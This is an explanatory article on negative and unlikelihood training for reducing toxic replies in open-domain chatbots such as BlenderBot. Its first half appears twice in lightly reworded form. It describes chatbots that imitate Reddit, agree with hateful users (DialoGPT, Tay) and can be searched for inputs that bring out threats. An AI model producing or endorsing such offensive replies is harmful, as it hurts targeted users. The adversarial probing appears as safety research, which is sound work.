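# Negative training on toxic and unsafe replies in open-domain chatbots

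## Why chatbots trained on human conversation turn offensive, and how training can count against a reply

An open-domain chatbot is a program meant to converse on any topic, rather than perform a single task such as booking a table. Since the late 2010s, developers have mostly built these chatbots by training a neural network on a very large number of human conversations, until it can continue a new conversation roughly as a person would. People are often rude to one another, so a network that imitates them learns to be rude too.

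One remedy is negative training, in which developers collect examples of replies they do not want and adjust the network to make those replies less probable. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) and DeepMind (an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company) tried several versions. During the same period, other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, filtered offensive text out of the training data or used a separate classifier to check messages. Nearly all of this work predates ChatGPT, and the chatbots were far smaller than today's.

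### How BlenderBot learned to converse

BlenderBot, which Facebook released in 2020, is typical of the chatbots of the period and was the baseline in several of the later experiments. It is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models, with an encoder that reads the conversation so far and a decoder that writes the reply. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller et al., 2020) describes versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Later papers mostly use the 2.7-billion-parameter version, under the name BST 2.7B.

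Training had two stages. The first, pre-training, used 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, posted up to July 2019. For each comment, the network received the thread above it and had to predict the comment one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before training, Roller and colleagues removed comments that were by known bots, contained links, came from non-English forums, or were very short or very long. None of these rules depended on whether a comment was offensive.

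Reddit threads are noisy group discussions, so a second stage of training, called fine-tuning, used four much smaller sets of conversations between paid crowdworkers. In ConvAI2, two strangers get to know one another, each playing a short invented persona. In Empathetic Dialogues, one person describes an emotional situation while the other listens, and in Wizard of Wikipedia, people discuss a topic in depth with access to Wikipedia. Blended Skill Talk, the source of the initials BST, mixes the three. The organisers had told the workers not to use toxic language. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model to the version before fine-tuning, 61% to 39%.

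The finished chatbot still writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, adds the most probable token to the reply and repeats. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. BlenderBot uses beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the top ten again. It also forbids replies shorter than 20 tokens, a crude rule that evaluators preferred to no minimum by 83% to 17%. No step in this procedure checks what a reply means or whom it might hurt. To change what the chatbot tends to write, one has to change the probabilities or how tokens are chosen.

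### What imitation carries over

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, measured how much of the offensiveness in training data carries over to a model's replies. They took 2,000 conversations from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, had models write the next reply, and ran an automatic classifier of offensive language on both the models' replies and the ones humans had written.

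| Share of replies flagged as offensive | Reddit conversations | ConvAI2 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| 2.7B model after pre-training on Reddit only | 19.3% | 8.1% |
| BST 2.7B, after fine-tuning | 10.0% | 1.8% |

The Reddit-only model offends about as often as Reddit users do, and in the politer ConvAI2 conversations it offends twice as often as the crowdworkers. Fine-tuning on cleaner conversation lowers both rates. Yet BST 2.7B is still more than five times as likely to offend in a Reddit conversation as in a ConvAI2 one, so the earlier training still has an effect, and much depends on what the other speaker has said. One reason, according to Roller and colleagues, is that these models tend to copy from the conversation they are replying to. They concluded that an abusive user could still provoke a chatbot trained only on filtered text.

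The classifier makes mistakes, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single percentage. A cruder check, which counts replies containing a word from a list of banned terms, flagged only 1.7% of BST 2.7B's replies to Reddit conversations. Most of the replies the classifier flagged therefore contained no listed word.

### Starting it, joining in, and contradicting oneself

A chatbot can be the first to say something hateful. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the instigator effect and gives Tay as an example. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its launch in 2016 because it was posting sexist and racist messages on Twitter. Unlike BlenderBot, Tay kept learning from its users after launch, so hostile users could teach it offensive language as well as provoke it.

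A chatbot can also agree with a user who has said something hateful, which Dinan and colleagues call the yea-sayer effect. The reply may be harmless on its own. "I know, right?" is friendly after a remark about the weather but offensive after a slur, and no list of banned words will separate the two cases.

Models also learn this kind of agreement from Reddit. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, against 13% of replies to inoffensive ones. They guess that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so the people who reply are the ones who approve. DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 reproduced the pattern, and both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe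 one. Dinan and colleagues sent DialoGPT 510 insulting generalisations about social groups, and over half of its replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree. Nobody had downvoted the comments, but DialoGPT was imitating what people on Reddit write when they side with an unpopular comment.

Self-contradiction is a different kind of fault because each sentence can be inoffensive. A chatbot may mention its two dogs and a minute later claim never to have had a pet. Roller and colleagues saw BlenderBot do this only occasionally, and less in the larger versions, though they expected unusual questions to bring it out. Imitation is a poor explanation, since people seldom contradict themselves so flatly. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) attributes the fault to the models' weak grasp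 of the language they produce. Developers can collect examples of contradictions and apply the same training penalty they use for the other two failures.

### The ordinary loss and how to measure its results

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For a human reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the likelihood loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that the human wrote next, given the conversation and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. At the level of scores, the human's token goes up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and every other token goes down in proportion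 to its own probability.

Likelihood training lowers the probability of replies the human did not use, whether they are insults or pleasant alternatives. If the human did write an insult, training raises the probability of that insult.

Researchers use two measures, perplexity and generation F1, to show that a safety method has not ruined the chatbot. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is lower when the model assigns higher probability to human-written text. On ConvAI2, Roller and colleagues report a perplexity of 15.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model after pre-training and 8.7 after fine-tuning, roughly the difference between choosing among sixteen equally likely tokens and choosing among nine. Generation F1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and a human's reply to the same message. If the chatbot writes ten words, the human wrote eight,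 and three are common to both, the F1 is 2 × 3 / (10 + 8), or 0.33. Real scores are lower because there are many good ways to answer a message. Xu and colleagues report 0.182 on ConvAI2 for BST 2.7B and 0.127 for its Reddit-only predecessor.

Neither number measures safety, and neither is a very good guide to quality. The 9.4-billion-parameter BlenderBot had a lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion one, yet in a direct comparison evaluators preferred talking to the smaller model 56% of the time. The measures are good for detecting damage, since a jump in perplexity after negative training means the model has become worse at ordinary conversation.

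### Two penalties

To train a model to avoid a reply, developers need, for each token in it, a loss that falls as the token's probability p falls. Two such losses were in use by 2019.

The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. The other option is to reverse the sign of the likelihood loss, so that training minimises log p. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) applied this to malicious replies.

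Both losses get smaller as the bad token's probability, p, falls, but they differ in how hard they push the token's score down at a given p. The model sets p through this score, and p changes with the score at the rate p(1 − p). The unlikelihood loss changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p), so multiplying the two rates gives a push on the score of exactly p. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. For log p, the rate is 1/p, so the push is 1 − p.

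| Probability of the bad token | Push under −log(1 − p) | Push under log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes down hard on a token the model is likely to produce and barely pushes once the token is rare. Minimising log p instead pushes gently while the token is likely, then keeps pushing at almost full strength even after the model has stopped using it.

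A toy calculation shows how far apart they end up. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, one of them an insult with probability 0.8, and apply a hundred updates directly to the scores, lowering the insult's score by the push in the table and raising the other token's by the same amount. Under the unlikelihood loss the insult finishes at about 0.005. Under log p it finishes below 10⁻⁸⁰. The eleventh update had already taken it below one in a million, and the other 89 bought nothing. (The comparison is not all in favour of unlikelihood. A chatbot that samples its tokens will still produce something with a probability of 0.005 once in two hundred tries.)

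In a toy example those 89 wasted updates are harmless. In a real network the same parameters produce every reply, so a push that never stops changes other replies too. The clearest evidence comes from later work on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. Minimising log p is a standard method there, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used it alone to make a model forget biographies of invented authors. The model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the push not shrinking, since it moves the model's output by a constant amount at each step however much the model has already forgotten. The same arithmetic applies to BlenderBot-era chatbots, although they were smaller and built differently, and the paper is about forgetting facts.

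Unlikelihood has its own weakness, at high probabilities. Its push against a token grows with the token's probability p, so it most strongly penalises the tokens the model is most sure of, which in a typical sentence are punctuation and grammar. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Negative Self-Distillation*, when they used a form of the loss to steer models away from careless mathematical reasoning. To address it, they added a gate that compares each token's probability with and without an instruction to reason badly, and penalises the token only where the instruction raises that probability, so commas are left alone.

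Both 2026 papers describe the danger as exploding gradients, which seems to me too strong as far as the scores go.

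## Why chatbots trained on human conversation turn offensive, and how training can count against a reply

An open-domain chatbot is a program meant to converse on any topic, rather than perform a single task such as booking a table. Since the late 2010s, developers have mostly built these chatbots by training a neural network on a very large number of human conversations, until it can continue a new one roughly as a person would. People are often rude to one another, so a network that imitates them learns to be rude too.

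Negative training is one remedy, in which developers collect examples of unwanted replies and adjust the network to make those replies less probable. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) and DeepMind (an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company) tried several versions. Others, and sometimes the same researchers, filtered offensive text out of the training data or used a separate classifier to check messages. Nearly all of this work predates ChatGPT, and the chatbots were far smaller than today's.

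### How BlenderBot learned to converse

BlenderBot, which Facebook released in 2020, is typical of the period and was the baseline in several later experiments. It is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models, with an encoder that reads the conversation so far and a decoder that writes the reply. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller et al., 2020) describes versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The 2.7-billion-parameter version is called BST 2.7B in later papers.

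The first of two training stages, pre-training, used 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, posted up to July 2019. The network was trained to predict each comment from the thread above it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before training, the team removed comments that were written by known bots, contained links, came from non-English forums, or were very short or very long, but none of these filters targeted offensive language.

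Reddit threads are noisy group discussions, so a second stage of training, called fine-tuning, used four much smaller sets of conversations between paid crowdworkers. In ConvAI2, two strangers, each playing a short invented persona, get to know one another. In Empathetic Dialogues, one person describes an emotional situation while the other listens, and in Wizard of Wikipedia, people discuss a topic in depth. Blended Skill Talk (BST) mixes the three. The organisers had told the workers not to use toxic language. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model to the version before fine-tuning by 61% to 39%.

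The chatbot writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The simplest way to choose a token, greedy decoding, takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. BlenderBot uses beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies, extends each with every possible token, and again keeps the top ten. It also requires replies to be at least 20 tokens long, and evaluators preferred this minimum to none by 83% to 17%. No step checks what a reply means or whether it might hurt someone. Changing what the chatbot tends to write requires changing the probabilities or how it chooses tokens.

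### What imitation carries over

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) measured how much offensiveness models learn from their training data. They had models write the next reply in 2,000 conversations from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, then used an automatic classifier to detect offensive language in both the models' replies and the replies humans had written.

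| Share of replies flagged as offensive | Reddit conversations | ConvAI2 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| 2.7B model after pre-training on Reddit only | 19.3% | 8.1% |
| BST 2.7B, after fine-tuning | 10.0% | 1.8% |

The Reddit-only model produces offensive replies about as often as Reddit users do, and in polite conversations it still offends twice as often as the crowdworkers. Fine-tuning on cleaner dialogue lowers both rates. But BST 2.7B is still more than five times as likely to offend in a Reddit conversation as in a ConvAI2 one, so a good deal depends on what the other speaker has said. One reason, according to Roller and colleagues, is that these models tend to copy from the conversation. They concluded that an abusive user could still provoke offensive replies from a chatbot trained only on filtered text.

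The classifier makes mistakes, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single percentage. A cruder check, which counts replies containing a word from a list of banned terms, flagged only 1.7% of BST 2.7B's replies to Reddit conversations. Most of the replies the classifier flagged therefore contained no listed word.

### Starting it, joining in, and contradicting oneself

A chatbot can be the first to say something hateful. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the instigator effect and gives Tay as an example. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016, less than a day after launch, because it was posting sexist and racist messages on Twitter. Unlike BlenderBot, Tay learned from its users while in use, so hostile users could teach it offensive language as well as provoke it.

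A chatbot can also agree with a user who has said something hateful, which Dinan and colleagues call the yea-sayer effect. A reply such as "I know, right?" is harmless by itself or after a remark about the weather but offensive after a slur, and no list of banned words can distinguish the two cases.

Models also learn from Reddit to agree with offensive comments. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, against 13% of replies to inoffensive ones. They suspect that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so those who reply are the ones who approve. DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

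Dinan and colleagues found a particularly clear case of DialoGPT imitating Reddit users. When they sent it 510 insulting generalisations about social groups, over half of its replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree. Nobody had downvoted the messages, but people on Reddit write this phrase when they side with an unpopular comment.

A chatbot can also contradict itself without saying anything offensive. It may mention its two dogs and a minute later claim never to have had a pet. Roller and colleagues saw BlenderBot contradict itself only occasionally, and less in the larger versions, though they expected unusual questions to prompt contradictions. Imitation doesn't explain these contradictions well, since people seldom contradict themselves so flatly. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues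 (2019) attribute them to the models' weak grasp of the language they produce. Developers can collect examples of contradictions and apply the same training penalty they use for the other two failures.

### The ordinary loss, and how to measure its results

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For a human reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the likelihood loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

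where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that the human wrote next, given the conversation and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. At the level of scores, the human's token goes up in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token goes down in proportion to its own probability.

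Likelihood training discourages replies the human did not use, whether they are insulting or pleasant. If the human wrote an insult, training makes that insult more likely.

Researchers use two measures of quality to show that a safety method has not ruined the chatbot. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how poorly the model predicts a human text. On ConvAI2, Roller and colleagues report a perplexity of 15.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model after pre-training and 8.7 after fine-tuning, which is roughly like going from sixteen equally likely choices for each token to nine. Generation F1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and a human's reply to the same message. If the chatbot writes ten words, the human wrote eight, and three are common to both, the F1 is 2 × 3 / (10 + 8), or 0.33. Real scores are usually lower, because there are many good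 ways to answer a message. Xu and colleagues report 0.182 on ConvAI2 for BST 2.7B and 0.127 for its Reddit-only predecessor.

Neither number measures safety, and neither is a very good guide to quality. The 9.4-billion-parameter BlenderBot had a lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion one, but evaluators comparing the two directly preferred the smaller model 56% of the time. The measures do help detect damage. If perplexity jumps after negative training, something has gone wrong with the model's ordinary conversation.

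### Two penalties

To train a model to avoid a particular reply, developers need a loss for each token in the reply that falls as the token's probability p falls. Two such losses were available by 2019.

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), to stop language models from repeating themselves. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) instead reversed the sign of the likelihood loss for malicious replies, so that training minimises log p.

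The unlikelihood loss and log p both get smaller as p, the probability the model gives the bad token, gets smaller, but how hard each one pushes depends on p in a different way. The model sets p through a score, and p changes with that score at the rate p(1 − p). The unlikelihood loss changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p), so multiplying the two rates gives a push on the score of exactly p. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation in full. Log p changes with p at the rate 1/p, so its push on the score is 1 − p.

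| Probability of the bad token | Push under −log(1 − p) | Push under log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes hard against a token the model is likely to write and hardly at all once the token is rare. Minimising log p pushes gently at first, then harder as the token becomes rarer, and the push stays near full strength even after the model has stopped using the token.

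A toy calculation shows how far apart they end up. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, one of them an insult with probability 0.8, and apply a hundred updates directly to the scores, each time lowering the insult's score by the current push and raising the other token's by the same amount. Under the unlikelihood loss the insult finishes at about 0.005. Under log p it finishes below 10⁻⁸⁰. The eleventh update had already taken it below one in a million, and the other 89 bought nothing. (The comparison is not all in favour of unlikelihood. A chatbot that samples its tokens will still produce something with a probability of 0.005 about once in two hundred tries.)

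Those 89 wasted updates are harmless in a toy example, but a real network uses the same parameters for every conversation, so continuing to push against one reply changes others too. The clearest evidence comes from later work on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget part of its training data, where minimising log p is a common method. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used this method alone to make a model forget biographies of invented authors. The model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the push not weakening as the model forgets, so that each step can still change its output by a constant amount. Avoiding insults is a different task from forgetting facts, but the arithmetic of minimising log p is the same.

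Unlikelihood has the opposite weakness. Its push grows with p, so it is strongest on the most probable tokens, and in a typical sentence many of those are punctuation and grammatical words. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the loss to steer models away from careless mathematical reasoning, addresses this with a gate. The gate compares each token's probability with and without an instruction to reason badly, and penalises the token only where the instruction raises its probability, which leaves most commas unpenalised.

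The push on any token's score never exceeds 1, so both 2026 papers overstate the danger to the scores when they describe it as exploding gradients. Mu and colleagues note that when the bad token's probability is 0.99, the upward push on each other token carries a factor of 99. But that factor multiplies probabilities that total only 0.01, so the upward pushes add up to 0.99, the same as the downward push on the bad token. The loss does grow without limit as the bad token's probability approaches 1, but the harm more likely comes from where the pushes are applied than from their size.

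### Why ordinary training continues alongside

A penalty doesn't teach the model what to say instead. When it lowers one token's probability, the softmax redistributes that probability among the other tokens, and the most likely of them gains the most. If that token is another insult, the penalty makes it more likely. Likelihood training on acceptable replies teaches the model what to say instead.

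Ordinary training also restores the probability of harmless words that negative training lowers by accident. A hostile reply consists mostly of words like "you" and "are", which the chatbot also needs for ordinary replies. He and Glass found that frequent words in their list of malicious replies sometimes received a low probability even in normal text, especially when ordinary training had little weight. Without ordinary training, the model could also avoid the penalty by writing nonsense, since nonsense contains no insults.

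The usual training loss is therefore a sum, which Li and colleagues write as the likelihood loss plus α times the unlikelihood loss, where α is a weight the developers choose. There is no agreed value for α. In Li and colleagues' experiments on repetition, only very high values raised perplexity, while Mu and colleagues, working with long chains of mathematical reasoning, suggest a value as small as 0.0001. He and Glass weight the likelihood loss instead, using 0.1 for one dataset and 1 for two others.

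*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained on the sum with log p could still end up producing gibberish, because the loss has no lower limit. He and Glass also limited when the penalty applies. Their procedure penalises a malicious reply only while the model gives it too high a probability, then moves on to the next.

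## Negative training on malicious replies, MIT 2019–2020

Before trying to train a chatbot not to produce insults, the MIT researchers He and Glass tested whether a polite one could produce them. For *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018), they wrote 200 short malicious sentences, such as "shut up" and "i order you", and varied them slightly ("oh shut up", "well shut up") until they had 1,000. Nearly all had seven words or fewer. For each sentence, they searched for a message that would make the chatbot likely to reply with it.

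They did this with chatbots trained on technical-support chat about the Ubuntu operating system, recorded telephone calls (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). People in the support chat and telephone calls are mostly friendly, and with greedy decoding the chatbots trained on those two datasets never produced a listed sentence. But greedy decoding makes a chatbot very repetitive, so developers who want variety use sampling instead.

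For replies generated by sampling, He and Glass counted a sentence as a "hit" if the search found a message that made the chatbot give the sentence's words, on average, as high a probability as it gives the words of real human replies. Even when they restricted the search to messages that resembled ordinary ones, about 20% of the sentences were hits on Switchboard, 49% on Ubuntu and 61% on OpenSubtitles.

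Copying explains little of this, since more than 70% of the Ubuntu sentences that passed a stricter version of the test appear nowhere in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. "I will kill you" seems to have come from innocent sentences in which Ubuntu users talk about killing processes (stopping programs) or joke that someone's mother might kill them for wiping a computer. The network generalised from such sentences without learning that the threat needs a joking context. He and Glass concluded that ordinary training teaches a model "what to say" but not "what not to say".

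### From expected risk to a training step

He and Glass published their remedy, negative training, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020, more than a year after first releasing it. Its starting point is a quantity called the expected risk. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the chatbot answers message x with reply y, and let c(x, y) be 1 if that reply is bad and 0 if it is acceptable. Then

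risk = average over messages x of Σ P(y|x) · c(x, y), summing over all replies y

For any one message, the sum is simply the probability that a chatbot using sampling gives a bad reply. Training has to find out how this risk changes with each parameter, but nobody can add up every possible reply. A standard identity gets around the problem. The rate of change of P equals P times the rate of change of log P, so

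gradient of risk = average of c(x, y) · ∇ log P(y|x), over messages x and replies y that the model samples

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to every parameter. In practice, this means letting the chatbot reply, ignoring the acceptable replies, and taking a step that lowers the log-probability of each bad one. Each such step is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed.

He and Glass take an insult from a list and search for a message that makes the chatbot likely to reply with it. Following the formula literally would be slow, because if a chatbot gives a particular insult once in a million replies, training would need about a million replies to penalise it once.

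This shortcut also changes the size of the penalty. For a one-token reply with probability p, the risk is p, and its gradient with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as the reply becomes rare. Taking the reply from a list removes the factor p and leaves 1 − p, which stays close to 1 however rare the token becomes, so the procedure needs a rule for when to stop.

It runs as follows:

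1. Take a malicious sentence from the list and search for a message that makes it a hit.
2. If the search succeeds, take one step that lowers the log-probability of the sentence as a reply to that message.
3. Take one ordinary training step on a real message and reply from the original conversations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sentence is no longer a hit, then move on to the next one.

He and Glass went through the list 20 times. They repeated the search for each sentence on every pass, because the network had changed and a different message might now produce the same sentence. A list of 500 sentences therefore required 10,000 searches.

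The stopping rule and the ordinary steps both guard against the collapse that minimising log p alone can cause. Yin, Liu and colleagues found in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) that this collapse takes only tens of steps in modern language models.

### What counts as a hit

For most of the 2020 experiments, He and Glass used the stricter test. A sentence counts as a hit only if the chatbot gives every word in it, and the end-of-sentence token, at least the average probability it gives to words in human replies. (This is the geometric average, the inverse of perplexity.) Very few sentences passed on Switchboard, so for that dataset they required only the sentence's average probability to reach the threshold.

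The threshold for a hit is low, at about 1 in 59 per word for the Ubuntu chatbot. "I hate you" has three words and an end token, so it could be a hit with a total probability of one in 12.5 million. The comparison with human replies is still reasonable, because people might say so many things that any particular human reply is also very improbable. A hit rate of 12.6% means that for 12.6% of the listed sentences, the search found at least one message that made the sentence about as likely, word by word, as something a person would write. It does not mean that 12.6% of the chatbot's replies are insults.

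### The experiments

The chatbots were small even for 2020. Each used an LSTM encoder and decoder, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. With one hidden layer of 600 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 or 30,000 words, such a network has at most a few tens of millions of parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as BST 2.7B. It accepted at most 15 words of input and produced at most 20.

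The training data consisted of 1.2 million words of telephone conversation, 16 million words of Ubuntu chat and 36 million words of subtitles. Only the subtitles contain many malicious lines.

He and Glass wrote 500 malicious sentences for training and a different 500 for testing. They also trained a separate model to paraphrase the training sentences, and repeated the experiment with 500 and then 2,000 paraphrases added to the training list. The table gives the perplexity on ordinary conversation and the hit rates on the test sentences, with no restriction on how natural the messages had to look.

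| | Before | 500 sentences | With 500 paraphrases | With 2,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu: held-out hits | 12.6% | 2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Ubuntu: perplexity | 59.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| Switchboard: held-out hits | 27.6% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Switchboard: perplexity | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles: held-out hits | 36.6% | 12.2% | 7% | 6% |
| OpenSubtitles: perplexity | 70.8 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 74.1 |

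Negative training lowered the hit rate on every dataset, including for sentences it had never penalised. Adding paraphrases helped most on Switchboard. Without them, the hit rate after training was 3.8% on the training list but 13.4% on held-out sentences, so much of what the network had learned was specific to the list. With 2,000 paraphrases, the rates were 1.3% and 2.6%.

When He and Glass restricted the search to natural-looking messages, the held-out rates started lower and also fell. With the most paraphrases, they fell from 5.2% to 0% on Ubuntu, from 21% to 1.6% on Switchboard, and from 13.6% to 3.6% on OpenSubtitles. These figures are more relevant to ordinary users, who rarely type strings of unrelated words.

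Replies counted as hits more easily in the Switchboard test than in the Ubuntu test, so the table does not show that the Ubuntu chatbot was safer. In the 2018 experiments, which applied the averaged test to all three datasets, Ubuntu had far more hits than Switchboard.

The 0% means only that this search found no message that brought out a held-out insult, and such messages might still exist. He and Glass ran a shorter search than in 2018 and note that a longer one finds slightly more. They also used the same kind of search for training and testing, so the results don't show how well the chatbot would resist a different method or a person.

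They describe the effect on perplexity as "little or no degradation". That is fair for Switchboard, where the largest rise was under 2%, and for Ubuntu, where perplexity rose by about 4% with the most paraphrases. It understates the change on OpenSubtitles, where perplexity rose by 10% with the original list, fell below its starting point with 500 paraphrases, and rose again with 2,000. They don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

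Negative training barely changed ordinary replies. The ten most probable replies that beam search found before and after training overlapped by more than 90%, which He and Glass attribute to the ordinary training steps.

### Harm to innocent words

Negative training penalizes every token in a malicious reply. In "i hate you", only "hate" is hostile, but the penalty also applies to "i", "you" and the end token. The sentences on the training list are short and mostly addressed to the user, so training penalizes "you" far more often than "stupid".

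Negative training made some common words less likely everywhere. The network could learn to avoid "you" only after "i hate", but making "you" less likely in every context also reduces the penalty.

He and Glass responded by exempting "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end token from the penalty, so in "i hate you" it applies only to "hate".

The end token had caused a more visible fault in a related experiment, in which He and Glass used negative training against dull replies. They penalised any reply that the chatbot gave too often, such as "i don't know". On Switchboard, this cut the most common reply from 37.4% of all replies to 9.8%.

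At first, negative training made the chatbot's replies long and ungrammatical. Every penalised reply ended with the end token, so the network learned to avoid producing it. Removing the penalty from that token altogether made replies extremely short, presumably because other words were still losing probability and the end token was gaining it. The researchers settled on a tenth of the normal penalty for the end token.

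Even with the exemptions, the penalty on malicious sentences was not very precise. He and Glass compared word probabilities before and after training and found that almost every word in these sentences had become less likely, though the effect was worse without the exemptions. In "i shall take my revenge", they wanted the penalty to fall only on "take my revenge". They left open whether the method could teach a chatbot manners.

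Exempting a list of words from the penalty also works poorly for hostile sentences made entirely of ordinary words. One of the Ubuntu targets was "no one will help you". If "you" is exempt, the penalty still falls on "no", "one", "will" and "help", all of which a technical-support chatbot needs. The sentence is hostile because of how the words combine, so there is no single bad word to penalise.

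The same problem recurs in unlearning for large language models. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, point out that penalising a whole document also makes a model unlearn words like "that" and "she". They train two helper models, one on all the text and one only on the text the main model should keep. The helpers can be simple statistical models of short word sequences or full language models. Wan and colleagues penalise a token and its immediate neighbours when the helpers' predictions for that token differ enough.

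On a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the main model scored 0.46 for truthfulness on the material it was meant to keep. Penalising every token alongside ordinary training reduced this to 0.39, while the selective penalty resulted in 0.44 or 0.48, depending on the type of helper. Both approaches removed nearly all the unwanted text. The selective penalty had a much smaller advantage on news articles, where knowledge of the retained articles fell from 0.55 to 0.17 with the full penalty and to about 0.2 with the selective one.

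Other researchers have tried to do without the helpers. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight the penalty by how uncertain the model is about the next token. The word "the" is usually easy to predict, so it gets little penalty, while a name gets a heavier one because many other names could have appeared in its place. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, have the model learn the weights during training, giving more weight to tokens it can suppress without getting worse at the text it should keep.

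These methods suit facts better than insults. The tokens that reveal a private fact tend to be names, dates and numbers, which stand out from the grammar around them, but a reply like "No one will help you" has no tokens that stand out in this way.

### Near-paraphrases and small models

The held-out test shows that the effect spreads beyond the exact sentences on the list, but not how far. The two lists resemble one another closely:

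| Training sentence | Held-out sentence |
|---|---|
| you are bad | you are really bad |
| you are stupid | you are so stupid |
| you shut up | can you shut up |

A network that has learned to avoid the sentences on the left needs to learn little more to avoid those on the right. He and Glass did not test longer abuse, politely worded prejudice or insults about a social group. Later work on unlearning gives some reason for caution even about paraphrases, because Yüce and colleagues cite evidence that a model can appear to have forgotten a fact and still give it when someone rewords the question.

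A fixed list also treats a reply as malicious regardless of the user's message. The criterion c(x, y) depends on both message and reply, so it could take the message into account, but the experiments did not use it that way. They therefore do not address a chatbot that agrees with a hateful user in words that are harmless elsewhere, such as "I know, right?"

The chatbots' poor quality is another reason for caution. Before negative training, the Switchboard chatbot gave the same reply more than a third of the time under greedy decoding. Preserving such a chatbot's conversational quality is much easier than preserving BlenderBot's.

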